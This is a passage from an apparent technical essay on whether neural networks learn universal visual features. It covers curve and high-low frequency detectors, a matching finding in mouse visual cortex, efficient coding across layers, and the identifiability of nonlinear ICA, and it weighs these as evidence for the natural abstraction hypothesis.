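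Large curve detectors get most of their input from smaller curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a small curve detector to a large one with the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid, with the positive weights along an arc, so the large detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Small detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights along the same arc. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network by hand, without training, to carry out this algorithm. Its responses to drawn arcs approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the units.

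Olah and colleagues show examples of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ considerably in depth and design. But they describe curve detectors as a feature one might guess in advance, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals.

Edge filters combine easily into a curve detector. Along an arc with a radius of 60 pixels, the direction changes by about 19 degrees every 20 pixels, so three edge filters spaced 20 pixels apart, each turned 19 degrees from the last, make a crude curve detector. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* presents a model of human vision that builds its curve units this way, from three Gabor filters on a common circle. Sigman and colleagues found that nearby edges in photographs also tend to lie on a common circle. For someone who accepts that image statistics explain edge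 filters, shared curve detectors should therefore add little evidence for natural abstractions.

### High-low frequency detectors

The other family was harder to predict. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, that respond to a fine pattern on one side of their patch of the image and a coarse or smooth one on the other. The photographs that most strongly activated one unit included a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, often in front of a blurred background. The researchers also drew patches with a different frequency on each side and varied the angle of the border and the ratio of the frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

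The article calls these detectors surprising because its writers would not have expected them beforehand. Olah and colleagues also report that the units confused them at first but seemed simple and elegant in retrospect. These remarks describe what a few researchers expected, and nobody had written down a list of expected features to compare with the results.

To see how the detectors work, the team approximated the network by removing the step that sets negative responses to zero. They then split the weights leading into the detectors into two patterns, using a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each pattern consists of a group of lower units and a map of where in the patch that group counts for or against the detector. One group responds to fine texture at almost any angle and the other to coarse texture, and all the detectors use the same two groups. For a detector that looks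 for fine detail on the left, the weights amount roughly to

response ≈ F_left − F_right − C_left + C_right

where F and C stand for the activity of the fine and coarse groups on each side. A detector for another direction uses the same groups with the maps rotated.

The team found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Each match was a single unit rather than a combination of several. They also repeated the factorisation in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 and found one fine group and one coarse group each time, with nearly opposite maps. InceptionV1 passes its signals through a narrow channel between the two layers, which might have forced this split, but similar factors also appeared in networks without that channel.

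*Zoom In* had called for comparisons like this one, in which the weights match as well as the features, but this one is fairly loose. The researchers compared pictures of the units by eye and did not measure similarity. They also set the number of extracted patterns to two, so the method could not have found a third. In an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, they found only three candidates, whereas the other networks had families covering every direction.

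### A prediction about brains

Olah and colleagues proposed a demanding test of universality. If artificial networks predicted a feature unknown to biologists, and biologists then found it, this would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

A mouse study by Ding, Tran and colleagues comes close to supplying the result (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026; preprint 2023). They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any picture. On pictures held out from training, predicted and measured responses had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

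For each neuron, the researchers then used these models to synthesise one picture that should excite it most, and twenty others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the best picture's predicted effect. The next day they showed the mice these pictures and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied pictures produced on average 75% of the response to the best one, fairly close to the prediction.

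For many neurons, one part of the picture could vary among different crops of one texture, while the rest had to show a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Pictures they rebuilt from this two-part description produced 86% of the response to the varied pictures, compared with 31% for pictures rebuilt as if the whole patch were texture.

The two parts also tended to differ in frequency. In a sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, the textured part had the higher median frequency in 77% of neurons and the lower in about 5%. The researchers then took photographs of birds, kept the outlines, and replaced each bird and its background with stripes of various widths and angles. The models predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to a patch containing an outline. The stripes on either side of the outline differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons,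 only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated simple cells mostly preferred patches of uniform stripes. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that artificial and biological vision may share this way of finding boundaries.

*Zoom In* named the candidate in 2020, before the mouse study, but the mouse study was not designed to test it. An early report by the same group, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022), *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, does not mention frequency in its title. In an open-ended search, researchers are less likely to see a feature where it doesn't exist, because they aren't looking for it. But it also means that nobody specified in advance what would count as a match.

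The match is only partial. In the artificial networks, both sides of the detector respond to texture in general. The fixed side of a mouse neuron responds to more specific content, and replacing that content with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%. The frequency preference is also modest across photographic patches, where the median correlation between predicted response and frequency was 0.09 on the textured side and −0.14 on the fixed side.

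Most of the frequency analysis, including the striped birds, used the models' predictions rather than recordings from the mice, so a convolutional model may have introduced the preference. Simulated simple and complex cells went through the same procedure and showed almost no such bias, which makes this explanation unlikely. A direct test would record the neurons' responses to the drawn patches from the network study, varying angle and frequency ratio in the same way.

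It is also unclear which species the result covers. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report that neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex prefer complex patterns that differ from the Gabor-like ones preferred in primates. Ding and colleagues say that comparisons with other species are needed.

The prediction has partly come true. Work on networks drew attention to an unfamiliar boundary signal, and mouse neurons respond preferentially to something like it. This deserves more weight than finding edge filters in another network, because mice never learned ImageNet's labels or saw the world through a camera that blurs the background. The feature therefore can't be merely a product of labels or photography. But the result doesn't show whether the feature comes from the statistics of natural scenes or from the usefulness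 of finding objects, because both apply to mice as well as to networks.

### What second-layer statistics predict

The derivation of edge filters covers only one layer. Adding another layer of plain ICA would change nothing, because the remaining dependence is between the sizes of the responses, and a second layer can use it only after a nonlinear step. *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013), for example, applies a nonlinear function to each first-layer output before repeating the procedure.

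Such a calculation can produce a high-low detector, as a small example shows. Suppose the first layer measures the amounts of fine and coarse detail on the left and right of a patch, giving four numbers, each with a variance of 1. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.6 between the two sides for the same kind of detail, 0.5 between fine and coarse detail on the same side, and 0.3 when both side and scale differ. These values are made up, but positive correlations are realistic, since busy regions tend to be busy at several scales and to extend beyond one patch. The principal components are then as follows.

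| Component | Variance | Gain after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| All four added | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Fine minus coarse | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| Left minus right | 0.6 | 1.29 |
| F_left − F_right − C_left + C_right | 0.2 | 2.24 |

The last row is the sum that the team found in the weights of the high-low detectors. It varies least, so whitening amplifies it most, as it did with the difference between two neighbouring pixels. The calculation does not involve objects. As with pixels, whitening does not determine the rotation. A preference for sparse outputs might select this rotation if sharp changes of frequency are rare but large, which is plausible for a photograph with an object in focus.

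Researchers had done calculations of this sort well before *Zoom In*. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, applied ICA to the outputs of modelled complex cells, which respond to edges regardless of their exact position. Their earlier model had produced contour detectors within one band of frequencies. The 2005 features combine activity from several bands at the same place, so the analysis predicts better edge and contour detectors, but not units that contrast one frequency with another.

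*A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images* (Karklin and Lewicki, 2002) describes a more closely related model. It drops ICA's assumption that the components are independent and learns which of them tend to be unusually strong or weak together. It can represent patterns such as "more fine detail on the left, more coarse detail on the right". Karklin and Lewicki report that it learned codes for abstract properties such as "object location, scale, and texture" without any labels.

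Researchers could have predicted curve and contour detectors, and to some extent they did. The tools for predicting high-low frequency detectors also existed, but these detectors still surprised the network researchers. An explanation found afterwards is less convincing than one written down beforehand, because a theorist who knows the answer can usually find some statistic that leads to it. High-low frequency detectors should therefore count as slight evidence for shared high-level features, with a likelihood ratio just above 1, while edge filters should count as no evidence. Training networks on random labels or artificial images and looking for the detectors at the same depth could settle much of this.

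### Units that nobody could name

Catalogues of shared features are also biased by what people can recognise. Suppose one unit in a thousand would pass for a high-low detector by accident. A layer of 250 units then has a 22% chance of containing a lookalike, and a researcher who searches several layers of several networks will almost certainly find some. If lookalikes were independent and equally likely to face any of eight directions, the chance that the layer would contain a complete family, with all eight directions, is less than one in a trillion. The families in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 are therefore much better evidence than the three candidates in the network trained on places.

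Even when a family of features is truly shared across networks, it is little evidence about the rest of its layer. AlexNet's high-low detectors are in its second convolutional layer. In networks of nearly the same design, Li and colleagues found no good counterpart for over a third of the units in that layer. The two findings are compatible, and the articles about named families would look the same whether or not the unnamed units matched.

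Units that respond to several unrelated things make the problem worse. Olah and colleagues attribute many of them to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several units and so stores more features than it has units. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a clear car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs. A catalogue of single units would include the car feature in the first of these layers but not in the second.

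Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such hidden features with sparse autoencoders. These small networks apply sparse coding to another network's internal signals, learning to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set. The known curve detectors leave gaps at certain orientations, and Gorton found new curve features that fill several of them. The method also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different directions, mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a remaining feature that responded to both directions. That remaining feature shrank as Gorton increased the penalty on activity.

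This partly helps the case for universality. Some units with no counterpart in another network may be mixtures of features that both networks contain, in which case comparing single units understates the agreement. However, Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. The method also favors sparse features by design, and its results depend on its settings, as the leftover curve unit shows. Gorton studied only one network, so the results can't show whether other networks contain the same hidden features.

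### How close these features come to objects

Curve detectors contribute to units in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. But they respond to the arc itself, so the rim of a cup and the edge of a round shadow activate them equally well.

High-low frequency detectors come a little closer to being natural latents. Of the 20 units in mixed3b that draw most heavily on them, eight help to detect boundaries, mostly between objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows that these boundary units combine several clues, including edges and changes of colour, and often ignore which side has the finer detail. A unit that ignores polarity can respond all the way round the grey dog's outline, so it gives a more stable summary of the scene than a unit that detects light on the left. This removes one of the difficulties with edges as natural latents.

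The detectors still respond to patterns, not objects. They are active where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers on the mouse study, said in a University of Göttingen press release that differences in texture and frequency are precisely the signals needed to separate an object from its background. These signals may be needed, but they aren't sufficient. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* describes texture cues as fundamentally ambiguous for this purpose and leaves open whether mice pick out objects or only tell textures apart. Primates clearly can pick out objects, because they also recognise an object by how it covers and uncovers the background as it moves, whatever its texture.

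## How far up the network image statistics reach

Nobody has shown that the influence of image statistics fades before the layers that represent objects. The sceptic and Hypothesis B both assume that it does, though they accept that image statistics shape edge filters, curve detectors and perhaps high-low frequency detectors. The derivations behind this view covered only one or two layers. If the influence continues into higher layers, it could be the mechanism missing from the continuity argument in *Zoom In*.

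### Eleven layers without labels

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested how far up image statistics reach using an eleven-layer network that learns only from the statistics of photographs. Each layer has a learned part and a fixed part, which is a bank of nine small filters. Eight are wavelets, short waves much like Gabor filters, each at a different orientation, and the ninth blurs. The bank slides over every channel, the map of one unit's responses across the image. The network keeps the size of each wavelet response and discards its phase.

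The learned part of each layer is a set of weights that mixes the channels at each position. To find these weights, the researchers ran photographs through the layers they had already built, averaged each channel over each picture, and computed the principal components of these averages across pictures. The strongest components became the layer's weights, and the researchers then repeated the process for the next layer. They used no labels and no error signal from later layers. Every second layer halves the resolution, so later filters cover more of the picture.

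The first layer in this recipe turns three colour channels into 27 and keeps them all, but the second produces 243 and keeps 64, and the last produces 4,608 and keeps 256. Discarding so much makes the result more like an abstraction than Bell and Sejnowski's filters, which lose nothing. The recipe also relies on a different version of efficient coding from the one that explained the first layer. Whitening turns strong components down and weak ones up, while this network keeps the strong components and drops the weak ones. Passi and colleagues justify the switch with a proposal by Hermundstad and colleagues that later stages of perception mostly have to estimate complex features from few samples, so they should devote their resources to whatever varies most. A success here would therefore support the broad idea that image statistics shape later layers, but not the principle behind edge filters.

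The researchers then tested whether people could interpret the top layer's channels. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each of the 50 channels with the highest variance, they took the 48 photographs that produced the highest responses and the 48 that produced the lowest, and split each set in half. A participant saw one group of 24 and chose which of two other groups, one high-response and one low-response, matched it better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

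| Network | Training | Correct matches | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components in every layer | 10,000 photographs without labels | 87% | 35 |
| Principal components in the last layer only | No labels, earlier layers random | 60% | 33 |
| Same design, untrained | None | 68% | 35 |
| Same design, supervised | One million labelled photographs | 96% | 38 |

People scored 68% on the untrained network, where guessing gives 50%, so fixed wavelets with random mixing already sort photographs in a way that people can partly follow. The untrained network covered 39% of the distance from guessing to the supervised network's score, and the network that learned principal components in every layer covered 80%. Learning them in the last layer alone gave a lower score than no learning, so the gain depends on building each layer on the statistics of the one below. People also tended to respond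 faster on channels with higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.37 between variance rank and reaction time.

### Predicting the brain and adding labels

Passi and colleagues also used the network to predict brain activity. They took recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks neural activity through blood flow. The researchers fitted a linear regression from each layer's responses to the activity at each point in the ventral stream, the visual pathway most involved in recognising objects. They fitted each regression on about 9,000 pictures per person and tested it on about 1,000 others.

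After learning from only 1,000 photographs, one for each ImageNet category, the unsupervised network predicted responses in the ventral stream much better than its untrained copy. Training it further with labels on the same photographs improved prediction again, but only from the sixth layer up. This hybrid also clearly outperformed a network of the same design trained only with labels. With 10,000 photographs, the hybrid and the purely supervised network did about equally well.

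The sixth layer is therefore roughly where labels start to matter in this design, and a classification test gave a similar result. Passi and colleagues froze up to five of the hybrid's early layers after the unsupervised stage and trained only the rest to recognise objects. Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas freezing five random layers caused a large drop. The hybrid also reached a given accuracy after fewer pictures, even counting those from the unsupervised stage. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each principal component, so it came from the components' structure and not merely from the size of the weights. It also shrank as the number of training categories grew.

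Passi and colleagues conclude that strong classification and brain prediction still require supervision, and that supervised learning and learning from image statistics complement each other.

### What the eleven layers leave open

Passi and colleagues built oriented wavelets into the network because they wanted to rely on a spatial code already known to be efficient. Their study therefore takes edge filters as given and does not show that image statistics produce the whole hierarchy from raw pixels.

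A high matching score also doesn't show that a channel represents an object. Suppose the pictures that one channel responded to most were all close-ups of green leaves, and those it responded to least were all white rooms. Participants would match the groups almost perfectly, although the channel might respond only to fine green texture. The test used only the extremes, 96 pictures out of a million for each channel, so it doesn't show how the channel responds to the rest.

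Another problem is that the choice of photographs in ImageNet already reflects human concepts. People collected them to illustrate a list of categories, and the photographers had usually pointed the camera at something. A learner can therefore pick up a good deal about objects from the photographs without seeing any labels. A camera mounted on a dog would record a much less orderly set of images.

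Finally, the study did not compare features between networks. Principal component analysis has one best solution (apart from signs and ties), so agreement between two copies of this network trained on the same photographs would be trivial. Passi and colleagues give this uniqueness as one reason for preferring this method to ICA. Networks trained on different random samples of 10,000 photographs gave similar results, but two networks can predict a brain equally well with different features.

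### Which learned weights agree

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard compared networks by their weights instead of their responses. Each weight in a later convolutional layer belongs to one position in the unit's small window and one channel from the layer below. Guth and Ménard studied the spatial positions and the channels separately.

To study spatial structure, they collected all the windows of weights in each layer of a VGG-11 trained on ImageNet and computed their principal patterns. The same few smooth patterns recurred in every convolutional layer from the second to the eighth, while the first layer had its own set. The patterns were similar for windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training on random labels gave the same set, slightly distorted.

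This agreement is impressive, but the patterns hold little of what a network learns. Guth and Ménard built networks with spatial filters frozen to five of the patterns and their negatives, and trained only the mixing of channels. These networks kept most of their accuracy, so the difference between a network that recognises dogs and one that recognises trucks must lie mostly in how they mix channels.

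Comparing the mixing weights takes more care because each network arranges its channels arbitrarily. Suppose a unit in one network gives its two input channels the weights (0.8, 0.6). Another network might carry the same two signals rotated, with the second signal in the first channel and the first signal, sign reversed, in the second. A unit there with weights (0.6, −0.8) computes the same response, although the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors is 0.

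Guth and Ménard therefore found the rotation that best aligned the two networks' responses, applied it to the weights, and compared the principal directions of the weights layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that a random rotation would score 0 and two samples from the same distribution of weights would score 1.

Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed closely, and that is the most agreement one can expect when the training images also differ. Networks also agreed well over a range of layers when they were trained on different collections, including CIFAR-100, five classes of CIFAR-10, and two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The similarity fell gradually with depth and faded towards the final classifier, where Guth and Ménard expect weights to become specific to the task.

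Random labels changed the first layer's energy profile only a little, but they had a large effect on the channel weights that Guth and Ménard studied. The similarity between networks trained on true and random labels was only about 0.2, yet networks trained on two different sets of random labels agreed up to the fifth layer. Networks that have to memorise arbitrary labels apparently settle on a shared way of mixing channels, which differs from the one that networks learn for real categories.

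Replacing the labels changed the middle layers more than it would have if image statistics alone determined them, so the sceptic is right that a purely statistical explanation weakens with depth. But the two ImageNet networks learned to recognise entirely different things and still mixed their middle channels in similar ways. This similarity seems to depend on learning real categories, but not any particular ones. It is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than edge filters are, because hypothesis B gives less reason to expect it.

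It is hard to say how much better. All the networks in the channel comparison used the same design, the same frozen spatial filters and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Guth and Ménard did not investigate what the shared directions respond to, which could be elaborate textures. The agreement also fades in the last layers, where one would look for a dog detector. A defender can reply that most concepts are of little use to a network trained on five classes, so its last layers have nothing to share with those of a network trained on a hundred.

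### Why independence is not enough

The sceptic could also try to extend the mathematics of the explanation to deeper layers. For linear ICA, Comon's theorem guarantees that separate learners find the same filters, but a deep network is not linear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that the guarantee fails if there is no restriction on how the hidden sources turn into data, because there are then always infinitely many ways to explain the same data with independent sources.

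A simple example shows why. Imagine pictures of a ball that vary in only two ways, the ball's size and its height in the frame. The two are independent, and percentiles describe each of them. A learner can then do the following:

1. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian distribution. Call the results z₁ for size and z₂ for height. They are still independent, because the learner has changed each one separately.
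2. Rotate them by 45 degrees, which gives a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Two independent standard Gaussians remain independent standard Gaussians after any rotation.
3. Turn a and b back into percentiles.

A ball at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for height has z₁ = 1.28 and z₂ = 0. Both a and b are 0.91, which puts the ball at the 82nd percentile on each new scale. The new scales are as independent as size and height, have the same distribution, and determine the picture just as completely. But neither is size or height, and a rotation by any other angle would have worked too.

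A nonlinear learner can transform any source into a Gaussian, so the shape of the distributions can no longer be used to identify the rotation. Linear ICA avoids this problem because it can't make that transformation. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes the general trick, a transformation that mixes the sources but leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

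A construction that goes back to Georges Darmois is even more awkward, since it works directly on pixels. If the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9 are Gaussian and both have brightness 1, the first output is the first pixel's percentile, which is 84. The second output is the second pixel's percentile among patches whose first pixel has the same brightness, which is 59. These outputs are independent across patches, because knowing the first pixel's brightness gives no information about where the second ranks among patches that share it. So the brightness of one pixel counts as an independent component. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that starting with a different pixel gives a different solution.

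Two networks could therefore extract perfectly independent features from the same photographs and have no feature in common. Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge filters by seeking independent features, but when that aim is applied without restriction to a deep network, it does not determine which features the network learns. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) consider it futile to interpret the quantities a model estimates if the model is not identifiable, which should worry anyone who wants to interpret networks.

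The theorem covers learners that may use any function. Real networks have limited designs and training rules that favour some functions, so the theorem does not imply that they will disagree. The eleven-layer network of Passi and colleagues avoids the problem because each layer can only mix the outputs of fixed filters, and the rule for choosing the mixture has one best answer.

But this escape ensures only that the answer is repeatable. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A model has statistical identifiability if training it again gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if the representation also matches the hidden variables that produced the data. Shared edge filters are evidence of statistical identifiability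 at most. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs something closer to structural identifiability, because it says that minds agree because of what is in the world.

### What restores a single answer

Changes over time can rule out the false solutions. Suppose the ball's size changes slowly and its height quickly, so that successive values have a correlation of 0.9 for z₁ and 0.1 for z₂. At any one moment, the rotated variables a and b are uncorrelated. But the correlation between a now and b a moment later is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, whereas true size and true height are uncorrelated at any delay. Training on video can therefore rule out the rotated pair, while training on separate pictures can't. If size and height changed at the same speed, the correlation between a and b would also be zero, and this test would fail. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*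 (2022) describes a general result that Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 for independent sources that each depend on their own past.

Other information that comes with the picture, called an auxiliary variable, can take the place of time. Suppose each ball picture is taken indoors or outdoors, and that z₁ has variance 4 indoors and 1 outdoors, while z₂ has variance 1 indoors and 4 outdoors. Over all the pictures, a and b are uncorrelated. Their correlation is 0.6 within the indoor pictures and −0.6 within the outdoor ones, so knowing where each picture was taken reveals that a and b are mixtures. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) bases a training method on this idea and suggests class labels as one possible auxiliary variable. A network recovers the sources by learning to distinguish pictures with their true label from pictures with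 a random one.

However, the sources must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known. They rarely are in real dog photographs, because a dog that fills the frame leaves no room for the background.

### Labels and linear mixtures

Ordinary classifiers have labels too, and Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that they can recover the hidden variables up to a linear transformation. They assume that each picture comes from a hidden vector z of length 1, that each class has a central vector v, and that the z of a picture scatters around the centre of its class in a particular bell-like way. When all classes are equally common, the log odds of class a over class b for a given z are

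κ (v_a − v_b) · z

where κ measures how tightly the classes cluster. A classifier's last layer computes its own log odds as β (w_a − w_b) · f(x), where f(x) is the network's representation of the picture, w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes, and β is a scaling constant. A perfect classifier gets the odds right, so the two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. With enough classes, spread out in enough directions, this gives as many linear equations as z has dimensions. The hidden vector is therefore a linear function of the network's representation.

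Two perfect classifiers trained on the same classes must then also be linear functions of each other. The labels also have to follow the clusters. If they were random, each would have the same mix of pictures, the log odds would all be zero in an unlimited data set, and the equations would give no information about z.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem first on simulated data. With five hidden dimensions and 100 classes, a linear readout of the network's representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the hidden variables. The figure fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5% with five dimensions but very tight classes. Some violations of the theorem's assumptions, such as ordinary Gaussian scatter, affected the result less than others.

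Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category of an object in artificial scenes, then tried to read off properties not mentioned in the labels. On one data set, the readout of an object's size correlated at 0.99 with its true size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from raw pixels. On photographs of a real robotic set-up, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.83, compared with 0.14 from pixels. Linear readouts from ImageNet classifiers could also predict most of the factors people annotated in a set of ImageNet pictures, although some, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, could be read from the pixels alone. They accept that the annotated factors are probably not the true hidden variables.

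Labels can make networks learn the same representations, but only up to a linear mixture. This is a serious gap for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner's discreteness condition rules out such mixtures, but under the theorem, one network could represent a gear's speed and temperature while another represents two blends of them.

ICA can close part of this gap because it undoes linear mixtures. Nelson and colleagues proved that if two training runs agree up to a linear transformation, whitening and ICA reduce the difference to the order and sign of the components, apart from a small error. When they compared two ResNet-18 classifiers, matching single units left an average error of 0.38 of the representation's diameter, while the best rotation left 0.21. ICA closed 40% of the difference between these two errors without any information about which responses corresponded.

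The choice of rotation also affects how useful a representation is. Nelson and colleagues took a large network trained to fill in hidden patches of microscope images of cells, and used its features to predict whether cells had received a given genetic treatment. On batches the predictor had not seen, whitened features worked better when rotated by ICA than when rotated randomly. This held for all six genes tested, with gains of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eichhorn and colleagues ran the same comparison on pixels and also found a small but consistent advantage.

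Their theorem about intermediate layers is more ambitious. If two runs of a model compute the same final output, their intermediate layers must also match up to a rotation, with an error of at most

ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model, and the layers above stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The reasoning is that layers which preserve distances cannot hide a difference in shape below them. But the bound loosens fast. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01, 0.46 when L is 0.1, and 1.73 when L is 1.

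The guarantee is also weakest for networks that abstract by discarding differences, such as those between dogs. A classifier that gives a black spaniel and a white poodle the same label has to shrink the distance between them to almost nothing somewhere in its upper layers, which makes L very large. The guarantee is strongest for networks that keep all the information in their input, such as those that reconstruct it.

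Other researchers restrict how the world may produce images. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that there is again a single answer, even without labels, if small changes in different hidden variables always move the image in perpendicular directions. If the true size and height in the ball example satisfy this condition, the bent and rotated scales generally violate it, so a learner that required perpendicular effects would reject them. Real scenes may not satisfy the condition, since moving a lamp and turning a face can change many of the same pixels in similar ways.

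### What follows for each side

If image statistics reach the upper layers, B is wrong about where their influence ends, and shared edge filters are the earliest instance of a general process. The support for this would come from studies of the upper layers, not from the filters. The reader who held 0.04 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.41 for C after seeing the filters might think the matching scores of Passi and colleagues are 1.5 times as likely under C as under A or B. C would then rise to about 0.51. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because people can recognise what a channel responds to even if no other network has that channel.

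This kind of agreement would also be a problem for the defender. If upper layers follow the statistics of the training pictures, as colour sensitivity did in Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, learners trained on different pictures should form different high-level features. Networks trained on human photographs might then agree on *dog* while an AI trained mostly on satellite images or robot sensor data did not. The inference to a wide range of minds would fail at its fifth step, even though the process had reached the upper layers.

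If the influence of image statistics stops partway up the network, as the random-label comparison suggests, any agreement on concepts must come from something else. When two networks trained on ImageNet's labels agree on *dog*, an obvious reason is that people labeled the dog pictures for both. Such agreement would be useful to an engineer, but it is poor evidence that the concept is natural. *I Don't Need u* (2021) argues that learners with different auxiliary tasks can't be expected to arrive at the same representation, because each representation serves its own task. Guth and Ménard's results with disjoint sets of ImageNet classes are a partial counterexample, although sorting one set of photographs into objects is much the same kind of task as sorting another.

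The hypothesis would have much stronger support if networks agreed because they had learned from how scenes change over time. A dog remains the same dog as it turns round, walks into the shade and half disappears behind a sofa, and any animal that can see can observe this without being taught. Passi and colleagues used still photographs, and Guth and Ménard's networks all trained on labels, real or random, so neither experiment tests this possibility. A better test would train networks of different designs on unlabelled video, preferably from cameras that no person was aiming, and compare what their upper layers represent.

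## Testing for shared objects and concepts directly

The alignment plans need AIs to share human representations of things like people, harm and promises. The most relevant evidence would come from finding such representations in several networks and checking whether they correspond. Vision networks can supply only part of this evidence, since a photograph can show a dog but hardly a promise. Even for dogs, a comparison can mislead. Two networks may look alike because they are large or because they learned from the same human-labelled pictures, or look different because the tool for extracting their concepts is unreliable.

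### Networks, measures and controls

The ideal test would compare networks that have nothing in common except the world they learned about, but in practice researchers vary one thing at a time. Comparing copies of one design that differ only in their random starting weights shows how much chance in training matters, but not whether a different kind of mind would learn the same concepts. Comparing networks with different designs, tasks and training images is more informative, as is comparing a network trained on pictures with one trained on text.

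The result depends as much on the measure as on the choice of networks. Suppose one network has a dog unit and a cat unit, while another has one unit that adds those two signals and one that subtracts them. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, each unit correlates at only about 0.71 with its best match in the other network. A linear regression can combine units, so it predicts every unit perfectly. Regression therefore shows whether two networks hold the same information. Only one-to-one matching tests the discreteness condition, because it shows whether the networks divide that information among their units in the same way. Other measures ignore units and compare which pictures each network treats as similar.

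Each control below removes one rival explanation of the results.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks of the same design | Random filters applied to photographs already produce the shared features |
| Different designs | Engineers built the agreement into the networks |
| Different training objectives | One task forces every network to learn the same features |
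| No shared labels | People sorted the pictures into the same categories for every network |
| Different training images | The networks agree because they saw the same photographs |
| Shuffled pictures, as a chance baseline | Large networks and many comparisons produce high scores by luck |
| Two runs of the analysis on one network | The networks seem to differ only because the tool is unstable |
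| Comparison with colour and texture | The shared features follow the look of an object, not its kind |

Random labels were the label control for the first layer, but they are less useful here. Training on arbitrary labels puts little pressure on a network to learn a dog detector, so not finding a shared one would prove very little. Self-supervised training, which derives its targets from the images themselves, is a better control.

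### Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions

In the best-known test of this kind, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for features that recur across networks and then tested whether human brains share them. One forum reader called the result some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

They first discarded the position of each response in the image, leaving a list of unit activities per picture. For each layer they computed principal components from 72,128 photographs and treated each component as a dimension. To score a dimension's universality, they used linear regression to predict it from each of the other networks in its set, then took the median accuracy on photographs left out of the fit. The score is near 1 for a dimension that can be predicted from most of the other networks and near 0 for one specific to its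 own network.

The brain comparison applied the same method to the fMRI recordings in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Chen and Bonner used the 872 photographs that all eight people had seen, and tried to predict each dimension from each person's visual cortex. The table shows the rank correlation between universality and this brain similarity. High-variance components are easier to predict from anything, so the last column controls for each component's variance rank.

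| Networks compared | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Allowing for variance order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design, different starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different designs, one task | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One design, different tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, different starting weights | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

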